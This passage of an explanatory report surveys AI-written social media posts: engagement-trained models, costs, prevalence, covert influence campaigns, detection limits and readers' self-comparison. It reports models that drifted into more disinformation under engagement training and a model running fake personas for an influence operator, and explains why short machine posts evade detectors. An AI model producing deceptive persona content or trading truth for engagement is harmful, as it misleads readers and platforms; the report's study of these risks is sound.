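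Likes are public on most platforms, so collecting them requires no survey. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, collected 226,775 videos about climate change and 2.76 million comments on them. Comments that expressed emotion tended to receive more likes, while informative comments received more replies. Given two random comments, a supervised encoder for Brazilian Portuguese picked the more popular one 88% of the time. Part of this accuracy apparently came from differences in length, since the encoder was right only 49% of the time, no better than chance, when the two comments were about equally long. Adding information about the video raised accuracy on these pairs to 76%.

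The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model, one on the 10% of comments with the most likes and one on randomly chosen comments. They did not post the results on YouTube. Instead, they estimated how popular each new comment would be from the real comments most similar to it in meaning:

estimated likes = (likes of the K most similar real comments, added up) / K

If the three most similar comments have 0, 1 and 20 likes, the estimate for K = 3 is their mean, 7. With K = 1, the model trained on popular comments averaged 7.25 estimated likes, and the other model averaged 2.20. For other values of K up to 5, the first model's average was about two to three times the other's.

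These figures are predictions. Real comments also receive likes because they appeared early or because the channel is popular, and a new comment does not gain those advantages by resembling them. As the example shows, one very popular comment among the similar ones can dominate the estimate. The study supports the modest conclusion that a model can learn to write comments that resemble popular ones. Comments that denied climate change had lower estimates than comments that accepted it, 1.91 against 3.23, and training on more extreme denial raised the figure only to 2.37.

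A model can also train on reactions to its own posts. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, built a training loop of this kind for three tasks: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and posting about the news. For the social-media task, the loop ran as follows:

1. The model read a news article and wrote two different posts about it, each preceded by some reasoning.
2. Twenty simulated users compared the posts. Each was a copy of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, playing a character with its own biography. It wrote down its thoughts and chose the post it preferred.
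3. The model trained on the post that won the majority, together with the reasoning behind it, which made similar posts more likely in future. The losing post was no longer used.

In a second version of the loop, which El and Zou call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the users' written thoughts. These may include the reasons a post won or lost, such as a striking figure or a dull opening, whereas a vote records only which post won.

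After training on 1,024 articles, the models wrote posts about 1,024 others, and simulated users compared these posts with ones written by the same models without this training. GPT-4o judged whether posts contained disinformation, meaning claims that departed from the article. The table shows the results of text feedback for two models with about 8 billion parameters each.

| Model | Share of comparisons won after training | Posts with disinformation, before | Posts with disinformation, after |
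|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama 3.1 | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou summarise the Qwen result as a 7.5% gain in engagement that came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate exceeded 50%, the rate expected if the untrained model were compared with itself. The 188.6% is the relative increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or about three more posts in every hundred. One disinformation post gave the death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, as 80 when the article reported at least 78. The share of posts that encouraged harmful behaviour also rose, from 1.60% to 1.86%.

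In the Llama model, the same training reduced disinformation by 29%. So a gain in popularity does not always mean a loss of truth in such loops, at least in the social-media task. Across all tasks, models and versions of the loop, El and Zou report more harmful behaviour in nine cases out of ten, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One possible explanation is that nobody in the loop checked the posts against the article, so a vivid false detail could win votes with no penalty.

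The other weakness is that one model plays all twenty characters in the audience, and they may share tastes that real readers lack. El and Zou tested the Llama model's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). They did not test the social-media posts on people.

None of these loops was designed to produce a particular emotion. A loop that rewards likes will strengthen whatever feelings lead people to click "like", and a reader who feels inferior after the beach post may well scroll past without clicking. Training for envy would require a different reward, such as readers' ratings of how envious they feel. Real readers would have to give a great many ratings, and simulated readers would be useful only if their ratings matched people's, which El and Zou did not test.

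### What a million posts cost

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, with one price for the prompt and a higher one for the output. The cost of N posts is

cost = N × (prompt tokens × prompt price + output tokens × output price)

Generating a million short posts with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, the model that wrote the posts in the Xiaohongshu experiment, would cost about $35 at its 2025 launch prices of $0.10 per million prompt tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. This estimate assumes that each post is about 50 tokens long, like the average donation appeal by GPT-4.5 (about 36 words), and that each prompt uses 150 tokens to describe the topic, tone and audience. The prompts would cost $15 and the posts $20.

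A better model can cost far more. GPT-4.5 was exceptionally expensive when it appeared in 2025, at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, and a million posts would have cost $18,750. Human writers cost even more. Caffier and colleagues paid 164 amateur writers a dollar each for a total of 327 appeals, which is about 50 cents per post before bonuses, or half a million dollars for a million posts.

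Text is thus a minor expense in any large campaign. Somebody also has to obtain accounts that the platform does not block and give them a plausible history, and cheaper writing does not reduce those costs. Human editing like that done on the Xiaohongshu posts is expensive too. If an editor spent one minute on each of a million posts, the work would take almost 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Anyone publishing at that volume has to publish most posts unedited, so evidence from small sets of edited posts may overstate the quality of mass-produced ones.

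### How much AI text platforms carry

Cheap text does not necessarily mean that platforms are full of it. Researchers estimate the share by running detection software on large samples, and the software makes two kinds of error: it flags some human posts and misses some machine-written ones. If both error rates are known, a simple correction gives the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

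Suppose the detection software flags 5% of posts, wrongly flags 3% of human posts and catches 80% of machine-written ones. The true share of machine-written posts is then (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or 2.6%, about half the flagged share. Where AI text is rare, small errors in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the estimate.

*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) is the broadest academic study so far of how much social media text is AI-generated. It covers about 2.4 million posts from January 2022 to October 2024. By the end of that period, its detector attributed just under 40% of posts on Medium and Quora to AI, but only about 2.5% on Reddit. Medium publishes essays and Quora publishes answers to questions, both of which chatbots write easily.

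La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, studied 51 large Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. They counted a text as machine-written only if their detector put the probability of that at 99% or higher, and they left out texts of fewer than 250 tokens. By this strict standard, AI text was a marginal share of the total, with monthly peaks of up to 9% in some communities. The highest peak among comments was 8.5%, in a community for teenagers in February 2023. Communities about suicide and mental health had very little AI text. A small fraction of users often posted much of the machine-written text, which received about as many votes as human writing. It was also warmer than human writing and contained more praise for other users, much like a chatbot's replies.

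More recent figures for Reddit show no sign of a large increase in machine-like text. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) analyses 223,775 comments from 149 communities and finds that such text did not increase faster in communities where people seek information than in others. This comparison does not rule out an equal increase in all of them.

For other platforms, the latest numbers come from Pangram, a company that sells detection software. According to PPC Land, it analysed 1,002,627 posts that users of its browser extension had scrolled past and agreed to share. The Decoder reproduces the shares that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated between April and June 2026:

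| Platform | Posts of 50 to 250 words | Posts of more than 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

Pangram has a commercial interest in high numbers, and people who install an AI detector may read different things from other users. But its figure of 3% for shorter Reddit posts is close to the earlier academic estimate of 2.5%, so the best available estimate for Reddit is a few percent. Pangram's figures for LinkedIn and X have no comparable academic check.

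All these counts omit the shortest posts. Pangram excluded anything under 50 words, so the typical GPT-4.5 donation appeal would not have appeared in its data. The counts also don't separate posts by purpose. Most AI text on LinkedIn is presumably self-promotion or business advice, and nobody has measured how much of it is meant to evoke a particular emotion.

Estimates of the share of AI-written text are higher for the wider web than for Reddit, but they depend heavily on method. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, put the share at about 24% of pages in all languages a month later. Both teams used the same open detector, but Visokay and colleagues added a second one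 for English pages, corrected for false positives and false negatives, and weighted their sample to match the web as a whole. If these choices can more than double an estimate for web pages, the figures for social media also warrant caution.

Political campaigns are among the users of AI-generated content. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) examined the websites, X posts and emails of candidates for American office, drawing on a list of 12,977 people. Detectable AI content increased significantly between 2023 and 2025, and challengers produced more of it than incumbents. Challengers may have less money for staff, which could explain the difference, but the study does not establish the reason.

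### What AI writing tools do to a conversation

A larger supply of text also changes the discussion around it. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, studied this with 680 Americans on a purpose-built discussion site. Groups of five discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income for ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI, while others had one of four tools: a chatbot, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation.

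All four tools made comments longer. Comments averaged 28.6 words in groups with the chatbot, compared with 18.8 in groups without AI. Conversation starters spread participation more evenly within a group. People with the chatbot or suggested replies said more often that AI would make them more likely to join online discussions.

Readers, however, gave more "dislike" reactions when any of the tools was available, and they rated comments as less informative and lower in quality when the group had the chatbot or the conversation starters. Participants in groups without AI thought that about 14% of the others were using it, compared with 38% to 44% in groups with AI. Møller and colleagues also report that the quality of a discussion declined after AI was introduced, even among people who did not use the tools.

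These results seem to contradict the donation experiments, in which readers liked the model's posts better than the human ones, but the settings differ. A charity appeal is a finished text from an organisation, and few readers expect a personal voice. In a conversation, people want an answer to what they just said, and many participants described the AI's contributions as generic or robotic. Most comments were also not the AI's own words. With the chatbot, only 13% to 16% of final comments overlapped directly with its text. The study therefore tested assisted writing, and a platform of fully automated posts could fare better or worse.

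### Covert use on real platforms

In the best-known field test of machine-written comments, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 of them in r/changemyview, a Reddit community where users present an opinion and invite others to change it. The test ran from November 2024 to March 2025 without the users' knowledge. Some accounts claimed invented identities, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. After protests from users and legal threats from Reddit, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

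In an early draft that had already circulated, researchers compared three kinds of comment on r/changemyview, where posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. Generic comments responded only to the post. For personalized comments, a second model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The remaining comments came from a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas.

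| Comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Generic | 17% |
| Personalized | 18% |
| From a model trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Ordinary users' comments, for comparison | 3% |

Personalization made almost no difference here, just as it hardly changed engagement with the model's donation appeals. Training on past successes gave worse results than a plain instruction, perhaps because a model that imitates successful comments may also copy features they share by accident. The comparison with ordinary users is less reliable, because the researchers chose which posts to answer and many users write only a line or two. The false biographies may also have mattered, since a supposed survivor's story appeals to sympathy, but the experiment did not separate their effect from that of the arguments.

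Governments and commercial operators have used the same techniques with less visible success. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that five covert influence campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models. The operators generated comments, articles and social-media posts, and some replied to their own posts to simulate a lively discussion. OpenAI rated each campaign's reach from 1 to 6, and none scored above 2, meaning that they posted in several places but hardly spread beyond their own accounts. In June 2025, OpenAI described further campaigns on TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook, including one that produced posts on both sides of American political disputes. Its investigators said that they had stopped most of these campaigns early and that using AI had generally not increased engagement.

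In April 2025, Anthropic described a more elaborate case involving its model Claude. A commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 invented personas on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided when each one should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral.

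A company can report only the campaigns it finds among its own customers, so these reports omit operators who run downloaded models on private hardware. Reach is also an imperfect measure of influence. According to Anthropic, the operator of the 100 personas wanted long-term relationships with other users more than viral posts, and view counts would not measure most of the effect of those relationships.

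## Whether readers and software can tell the posts from human ones

### How well ordinary readers do

The operator of the 100 invented personas needed other users to take them for people, and text alone is often enough to achieve that. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) started with six real LinkedIn posts written before 2020, before chatbots could have helped write them. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma 3, each revised every post in four ways. The 214 participants each read one original and three revised posts, never two versions of the same post, and judged whether a human had written each one without AI.

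| Kind of post | Judged human | Judged AI | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 67.3% | 22.4% | 10.3% |
| AI-altered | 42.8% | 43.0% | 14.2% |

Counting "don't know" as a miss, 49.1% of all answers were correct, which Joos and colleagues describe as near chance. But this figure depends on the mix of posts. Three quarters of them were AI-altered, so a participant who answered "AI" every time would have scored 75%. The two rows of the table show that readers suspected AI about twice as often when a model had revised the post, so they could tell the two kinds apart to some extent. If the two kinds had been equally common, about 62% of the definite answers would have been correct.

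The posts were also human drafts that a model had polished, so most of the ideas and some of the wording came from a person. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) used discussions written entirely by a model. The 203 participants saw a Reddit post with two discussions side by side, one real and one generated, and had to pick the real one. They succeeded 61% of the time overall, 66% when GPT-4o had written the generated discussion and 56% when a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had.

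Bouleimen and colleagues point out that an error rate of 39% exceeds the 30% traditionally associated with passing the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether people can distinguish its conversation from a person's. The 30% threshold is a low bar, because random guessing would produce an error rate of 50%. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before the experiment, and correctly predicted that Llama would be harder to spot. Participants did best with eight comments and were close to guessing with sixteen, contrary to the researchers' prediction that longer discussions would be easier to judge.

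A third experiment, in *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025), used single tweets about controversial subjects such as Brexit and abortion. The 250 participants were right 61.2% of the time when the machine-written tweets came from GPT-4o. The researchers also found that posts from models further trained on a platform's own posts are harder for both readers and software to detect.

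Ordinary readers scored slightly above 60% in three different tests, at least when human and machine text were equally common. Some results are worse. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people rated fragments of news, and their ratings of human and machine text were almost identical (d = 0.04).

In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices from 2025 and 2026 and concluded that people generally cannot identify AI output reliably better than chance. Only 2 of the 24 results on text were clearly above 50%. However, the review calculates its margins of error from the number of participants, not the number of judgements. If 20 people are right 65% of the time, the interval runs from 43% to 82%, which includes 50% even if each person judged a hundred texts. Several of the studies had fewer than 20 participants. The review is therefore good evidence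 that people are unreliable, but it does not show that they see no difference.

### The assumption that a person wrote it

In the LinkedIn experiment, participants judged human posts to be human three times as often as they judged them to be AI, but were evenly split on the altered posts. They seem to have assumed that a person had written each post unless something looked wrong. A study of only 21 women in Ramos's review suggests how much this assumption can affect accuracy. Participants who knew that their chat partner might be a program identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had no warning.

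If 2.5% of posts on a platform are machine-written, as one estimate for Reddit suggests, a reader who assumes every author is human is right 97.5% of the time but misses every machine-written post. Accuracy in a laboratory is thus a poor guide to how well readers detect such posts in a feed, where nobody asks them who wrote each one. Joos and colleagues therefore regard their detection rate as an upper limit.

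Readers sometimes suspect AI authorship without being asked about it. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers and found that 4.4% alleged AI authorship. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and no more than 6% for any other category. Some reviewers had evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist, but others used "AI-generated" as shorthand for shallow or formulaic writing. If social-media users reason the same way, they may be more suspicious of a dull post by a human than of a vivid one by a model.

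### Readers who know the models well

Some people are much better than others at recognizing machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), annotators labeled 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI-generated and explained their decisions. The machine-written articles came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-pro, and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five of the annotators often used language models for writing but had no special training. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article, fewer errors than most of the detection software made.

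Their explanations relied heavily on particular words, but they also noticed subtler features that are hard for software to assess. This makes sense because people who read a model's drafts every day learn its recurring phrases and habits, while people who rarely use chatbots don't get that practice. Among 58 participants in the Reddit experiment who were right at least 80% of the time, most also mentioned style as a clue, especially the lack of sarcasm and humour. Many found the generated comments too polite, formal or agreeable.

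The figure of one error in 300 is for a group, though. If each annotator is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of five is right 99% of the time. Under the same assumption, five ordinary readers who are each right 61% of the time reach only 70%. The articles also gave the annotators far more text than a social-media post would, so it is uncertain how well one frequent user would do with a single 40-word post.

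### What a trained classifier can detect

Some detectors are supervised encoders and some are prompted classifiers. Others measure how predictable a text's words are, since models tend to choose more predictable words than people do.

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) uses an encoder to test how closely models can imitate real users. The researchers collected replies by users of X, Bluesky (a similar short-post platform) and a political community on Reddit. Nine freely downloadable models wrote one-sentence replies to the same messages. In the standard method, the model also received a description of the user it was imitating. The researchers trained the encoder on equal numbers of human and machine replies and tested it on replies it had not seen.

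With the standard method, the encoder was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform, compared with 50% for guessing. Pagan and colleagues then tried to make the replies more human-like by giving the models more material from each user, training them further and selecting among several drafts. After all these adjustments, the encoder was still right about 70% to 80% of the time. Replies on X were the hardest to detect, and those on Reddit were generally the easiest.

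To find out how the models' posts differed from human ones, the researchers trained another classifier on features that people can interpret, such as word length, hashtags, emojis, sentiment and toxicity (a program's score for rude or hateful language). They also compared how often the texts used words from 194 topics and emotions. At first there were many differences, such as how the models used hashtags and emojis on X. The adjustments removed many of these differences, and average word length became the most useful clue. But toxicity remained useful and became more important on X and Reddit. Differences in positive emotion persisted on X and Bluesky, and in negative emotion on Reddit.

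Emotional tone is probably harder to correct than format because it depends on the situation. A model can learn from a few examples that a user never adds hashtags, but whether that user would answer a particular politician with a joke or an insult depends on earlier quarrels and the rest of the conversation, most of which the model did not see. Training models as assistants may also contribute to the mismatch in tone by making them unusually calm and polite. The versions of Llama and Mistral without instruction training were harder to detect than those with it, which is consistent with this, although the comparison measured detectability in general and not emotion alone.

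Toxicity may be a weaker clue on a lifestyle platform, where human users are presumably less rude than in a political forum. The models were also imitating users and were not instructed to make readers feel a particular emotion. Nobody has tested whether posts designed to cause envy or pity show the same traces.

### Sounding human and saying the same thing

Pagan and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning each generated reply was to the real user's reply, on a scale where 1 means identical. The adjusted models wrote 20 drafts for each message. The researchers picked either the draft closest in meaning to the real reply or the one a classifier was most likely to mistake for human. The table gives the median similarity.

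| Platform | Standard method | Draft closest in meaning | Draft that seemed most human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

Choosing the most human-seeming draft thus reduced similarity on all three platforms. The same draft came first on both criteria only 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Pagan and colleagues argue that people's style is variable, emotional and loosely tied to the context, so a model that reproduces these qualities drifts from the content. For example, a curt, sarcastic answer might look more human than a careful one but leave out the user's actual objection.

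This trade-off matters a great deal to a social scientist who wants a model to stand in for a particular respondent, but less to somebody running fake accounts, who only needs a believable post with a certain message. The scores also lack a human baseline. Two people who answer the same tweet may say entirely different things, so a similarity of 0.19 does not by itself mean that the model misunderstood anything.

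### How a post can fool readers and still carry traces

If readers are right about 60% of the time and a classifier 70% to 80%, the classifier is using information that readers miss. Pagan and colleagues suggest that people judge whether a text seems plausible on the surface and overlook small differences in language. A classifier can combine many such differences.

Suppose that human and machine posts differ slightly in average word length, with an effect size d of 0.4. If word length is normally distributed, the best cut-off on this clue alone classifies 58% of posts correctly. Ten independent clues of the same strength combine to an effect size of 0.4 × √10, or 1.26, which raises accuracy to 74%. No single post looks strange, and a reader who notices only one or two clues does little better than guess. Real clues overlap, so reaching 74% might take more than ten.

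The classifier also had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled replies, including replies by the model it was tested on, whereas most readers in the experiments saw a handful of texts. The 70% to 80% result shows that the traces exist, but a platform usually does not know which model an operator uses, so its detector may find them less often.

### Why short posts are difficult

The same arithmetic explains why length matters. Small differences between human and machine writing add up over many sentences, and a typical post has too few. If a single sentence separates the two with an effect size of 0.4, a detector is right 58% of the time after one sentence, 79% after 16 and 98% after 100.

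*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using messages from Reddit and Telegram and machine-written imitations of them. It reports the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random machine-written text higher than a random human one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

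| Detector | Under 50 characters | 50 to 150 characters | Over 150 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, which measures predictability | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Encoder trained on similar messages | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The trained encoder did well even on very short messages, but only when they resembled its training data. On tweets from real automated accounts, its AUC fell to 0.71. It was also much weaker in Chinese (0.73) than in the 16 other languages (0.93 to 0.98), which matters for Chinese posts such as those on Xiaohongshu.

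Short machine-written posts about disasters were even harder to detect. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) compared human posts from nine disasters with versions written by a 7-billion-parameter model adapted to the task. Fourteen combinations of detection method and underlying model, used without further training, had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.52. At a setting meant to produce few false alarms, the best caught 3.6% of the machine-written posts.

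Training on other disaster posts raised one detector's AUC to 0.82. But Zhou and Zhan found that it relied heavily on superficial features such as hashtags, punctuation and length. When they evened these out, its AUC for distinguishing original human posts from factual machine posts fell from 0.73 to 0.59. The detector also gave different scores to factual and emotional versions of the same machine-written post. Such a detector may partly measure emotional style, so changing a post's tone can change whether it is classified as human or machine-written.

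### Tests on the models of 2026

Pagan and colleagues tested nine models, eight with between 4 and 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Text from the largest was no harder to detect than text from the others. But Trokhymovych and colleagues found that messages from a model with 235 billion parameters were harder to detect than those from one with 8 billion, so results for small models may not apply to the best current ones. Older benchmarks have the same limitation, and the scores from RAID, published in 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. According to Zhou and Zhan, RAID varied which model wrote the texts, their subject and length, and how they were later altered.

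The closest test on current models is *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). It covers 36,427 documents, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews, averaging about 750 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, prompted to classify the texts, and Pangram 4.1, the latest version of the commercial detector, each caught 97% of the texts that were entirely AI-generated. Of 9,687 English texts known to be human-written, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but Gemini's result does not depend on Pangram's software.

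General models have improved quickly at this task. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o from 2024 correctly identified the authorship of 55% of the texts, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. The detectors did nearly as well on 200 stories from after their training data ended. Human drafts polished by AI, like the LinkedIn posts, were harder, and Fable recognised the AI's part in the wording in 81% of the texts whose ideas came from a person.

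These results show that current models still leave traces in long texts that other models can find, but they provide little evidence about two-sentence posts. Desai and colleagues used Reddit comments to identify individual human authors, but did not measure how well their detectors separate machine-written comments from human ones. The near-chance results for disaster posts came from a small, adapted model. No published test has yet used the best models of 2026 both to write and to detect short emotional posts.

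### False accusations when few posts are machine-written

A detector's error rates do not say how often its accusations are right. That also depends on how common machine-written posts are. If p is their share, the proportion of flagged posts that really are machine-written is

correct flags = p × detection rate / (p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

The table compares three detectors on a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, of which 250 (2.5%) are machine-written. The first correctly classifies 75% of human posts and 75% of machine posts. The second has the 1.7% false-alarm rate that *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* reports for Reddit and an assumed detection rate of 80%. The third does as well as Gemini did on long documents.

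| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Machine posts caught | Human posts flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 188 | 2,438 | 7% |
| 1.7% | 80% | 200 | 166 | 55% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 243 | 1 | More than 99% |

At 75% accuracy, roughly the level in the hardest tests by Pagan and colleagues, 13 out of 14 accusations would be false. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, nearly half of the flagged users would be innocent. The same detector made such errors in practice, flagging about 1.3% of Reddit posts from January to November 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lets more machine-written posts through.

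The lowest rate in the table also depends on a narrow definition of AI text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false alarms when only "AI" verdicts from the detector GPTZero count as AI use, but about ten times as many when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts count too. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) warns that even Pangram can have a high false-alarm rate under other definitions of AI text. No detector can therefore settle whether a user who let a chatbot correct her spelling has broken a rule, so a moderator has to decide.

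Detectors also raise more false alarms for some groups than for others. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested public detectors on Kazakh, and one flagged 81.4% of the human passages as machine-written. A platform that used this detector worldwide would falsely accuse most of its Kazakh-speaking users.

An account is easier to judge than a single post. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged their detectors' scores over each account's messages, one detector's AUC on tweets from real automated accounts rose from 0.72 to 0.99. With 20 messages per account, it was about 0.97. However, those accounts dated from 2023 or before and had revealed in earlier messages that they were automated, so careful operators today would probably be harder to catch. Trokhymovych and colleagues also advise against automatic bans and want a person to review any case before a platform punishes the user.

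## What the posts do to readers' view of themselves

Readers who mistake a machine-written post for a human one can compare themselves with a person who does not exist. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on how such comparisons affect readers, using posts by real people or profiles made to look real. Their results give a baseline for judging the effects of posts by language models.

### Experiments with posts by people

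*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison Targets* (McComb, Vanman and Tobin, 2023) combined 48 studies with 7,679 participants, three quarters of them women, with an average age of 22. In each study, researchers randomly assigned some participants to look at people who seemed better off, or to browse social media as usual. The comparison group looked at neutral content or at people who seemed worse off. In one experiment, participants who viewed a fit, attractive stranger's profile reported lower self-esteem than those who viewed a less fortunate stranger's.

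The table shows the average effects as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a small-sample correction. A negative value means participants felt worse after the upward content.

| Outcome | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Body image | −0.31 | −0.41 to −0.22 |
| Self-esteem | −0.21 | −0.31 to −0.10 |
| Mental health (anxiety and depression) | −0.21 | −0.34 to −0.09 |
| Subjective well-being (mood, life satisfaction and envy) | −0.19 | −0.27 to −0.11 |
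| All outcomes | −0.24 | −0.29 to −0.19 |

These effects are all small. At g = −0.24, a randomly chosen viewer of upward content would feel worse than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the content made no difference. An effect of 0.19 is about one point on the negative-affect scale of PANAS.

The true effects may be smaller still, because researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a typical sign of this bias, although a second statistical test did not detect it. McComb and colleagues estimated that nine studies were missing, and filling in plausible values for them reduced the overall effect to −0.18.

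A model by the psychologist Thomas Mussweiler may explain why people feel worse, on average, when they could feel inspired. In this model, a reader first makes a quick guess about whether she resembles the other person, then searches her memory for facts that fit the guess. If a commuter decides that she is much like the narrator of the beach post, she may remember her own good weekends and feel that she could have such a life. If she decides that they have little in common, she remembers the packed train and thinks less of her own life. McComb and colleagues cite an earlier review of more than 60 years of research, which found that people usually contrast themselves with those better off and see themselves as more like those people only after special prompting. But that review found no significant effect on mood or self-esteem.

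The results also depend on what the comparison group saw. Upward content lowered scores by 0.27 relative to neutral content, but by only 0.16 relative to downward content. Subtracting the two figures suggests that downward content left people about 0.11 worse off than neutral content, though this estimate is rough because the figures come from different experiments. The results don't support the idea that seeing less fortunate people makes readers feel better about themselves, since that would have made the difference from downward content the larger of the two.

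Most of the studies dealt with appearance and used attractive images, so they may be a poor guide to short texts about work or family. Exposure was usually very brief, and few participants came from outside Western countries. Many researchers assumed that participants were comparing themselves with others but didn't measure whether they did. However, ordinary browsing had about the same effect as material chosen to provoke upward comparison, so the effect is less likely to come from unusually flattering laboratory profiles.

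### Comparison in everyday use

Surveys cover a longer period than experiments but provide weaker evidence about causes. *"Looking up" linked to feeling down* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 54 samples with 36,583 people, most of them surveyed once. People who compared themselves more with those who seemed better off on social media tended to score worse on every outcome. The correlation was 0.44 for a group of feelings that included envy, loneliness and dissatisfaction with one's body, 0.38 for anxiety, 0.31 for depression, 0.27 for lower well-being and 0.26 for lower self-esteem. The links did not differ detectably between Western and Eastern samples.

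To compare these figures with the experiments, one can convert an effect size into a correlation. For two groups of equal size,

r = d / √(d² + 4)

so the experimental effect of 0.21 on self-esteem corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10, well under half the 0.26 in the surveys. People with low self-esteem may compare themselves with others more, which would raise the correlation in surveys but not the effect in experiments. Surveys also ask about long-standing habits, while a typical experiment involves a few minutes of viewing, so the experiments could equally well understate the effect of years of use.

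Lei and colleagues also included some experiments, which had an average correlation of 0.44. This would be a far larger effect than McComb and colleagues found, but it comes from few studies and has a wide confidence interval (0.26 to 0.58). McComb and colleagues included many more experiments and searched for unpublished ones, so their lower figure is probably the better estimate.

Comparison also explains only a little of how people feel about themselves. In *The associations between social comparison on social media and young adults' mental health*, Le Blanc-Brillon, Fortin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 139 Instagram users and later 413 users of Instagram or Facebook. The amount of upward comparison (comparison with people who seem better off) and how far above themselves users placed those people accounted for 6% to 9% of the differences in self-esteem and depressive symptoms. Frequent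 users made less extreme comparisons than occasional ones. In the first survey, they also had slightly higher self-esteem (a correlation of 0.18), so heavy use does not necessarily go with a poor self-image.

Some comparisons may do no harm. Tibber, Zhang and Wang (2026) questioned 114 Chinese undergraduates five times a day for 21 days about their upward comparisons and their well-being. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, comparisons of wealth and similar outward success were not associated with lower well-being. When made online, these comparisons were accompanied or followed by more positive mood and less loneliness. Tibber and colleagues suggest that the benefits, or at least a reduction in harm, may appear only after a delay. If so, an experiment that ends minutes after the last post would measure only the initial harm.

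Evidence on lasting effects is weak. *Social media, body image, and the question of causation* (2021) reports a correlation of about −0.08 between social-media use and body image in studies that followed people over time, which means that use accounts for less than 1% of the differences in body image between people. This figure covers social-media use in general, but reading mostly enviable posts could have a stronger effect.

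### Cheerful and gloomy posts on Xiaohongshu

Research on Xiaohongshu also suggests that posts about less fortunate people can upset readers. *Navigating social media's emotional paradox* (Gu, Chiu and colleagues, 2025), a newspaper article by the researchers themselves, describes how 43 Hong Kong students aged 18 to 23 reacted to 8,743 posts over one week, about 200 each. Michelle Mingyue Gu and Jiapei Gu worked on both this research and the experiment with model-written posts.

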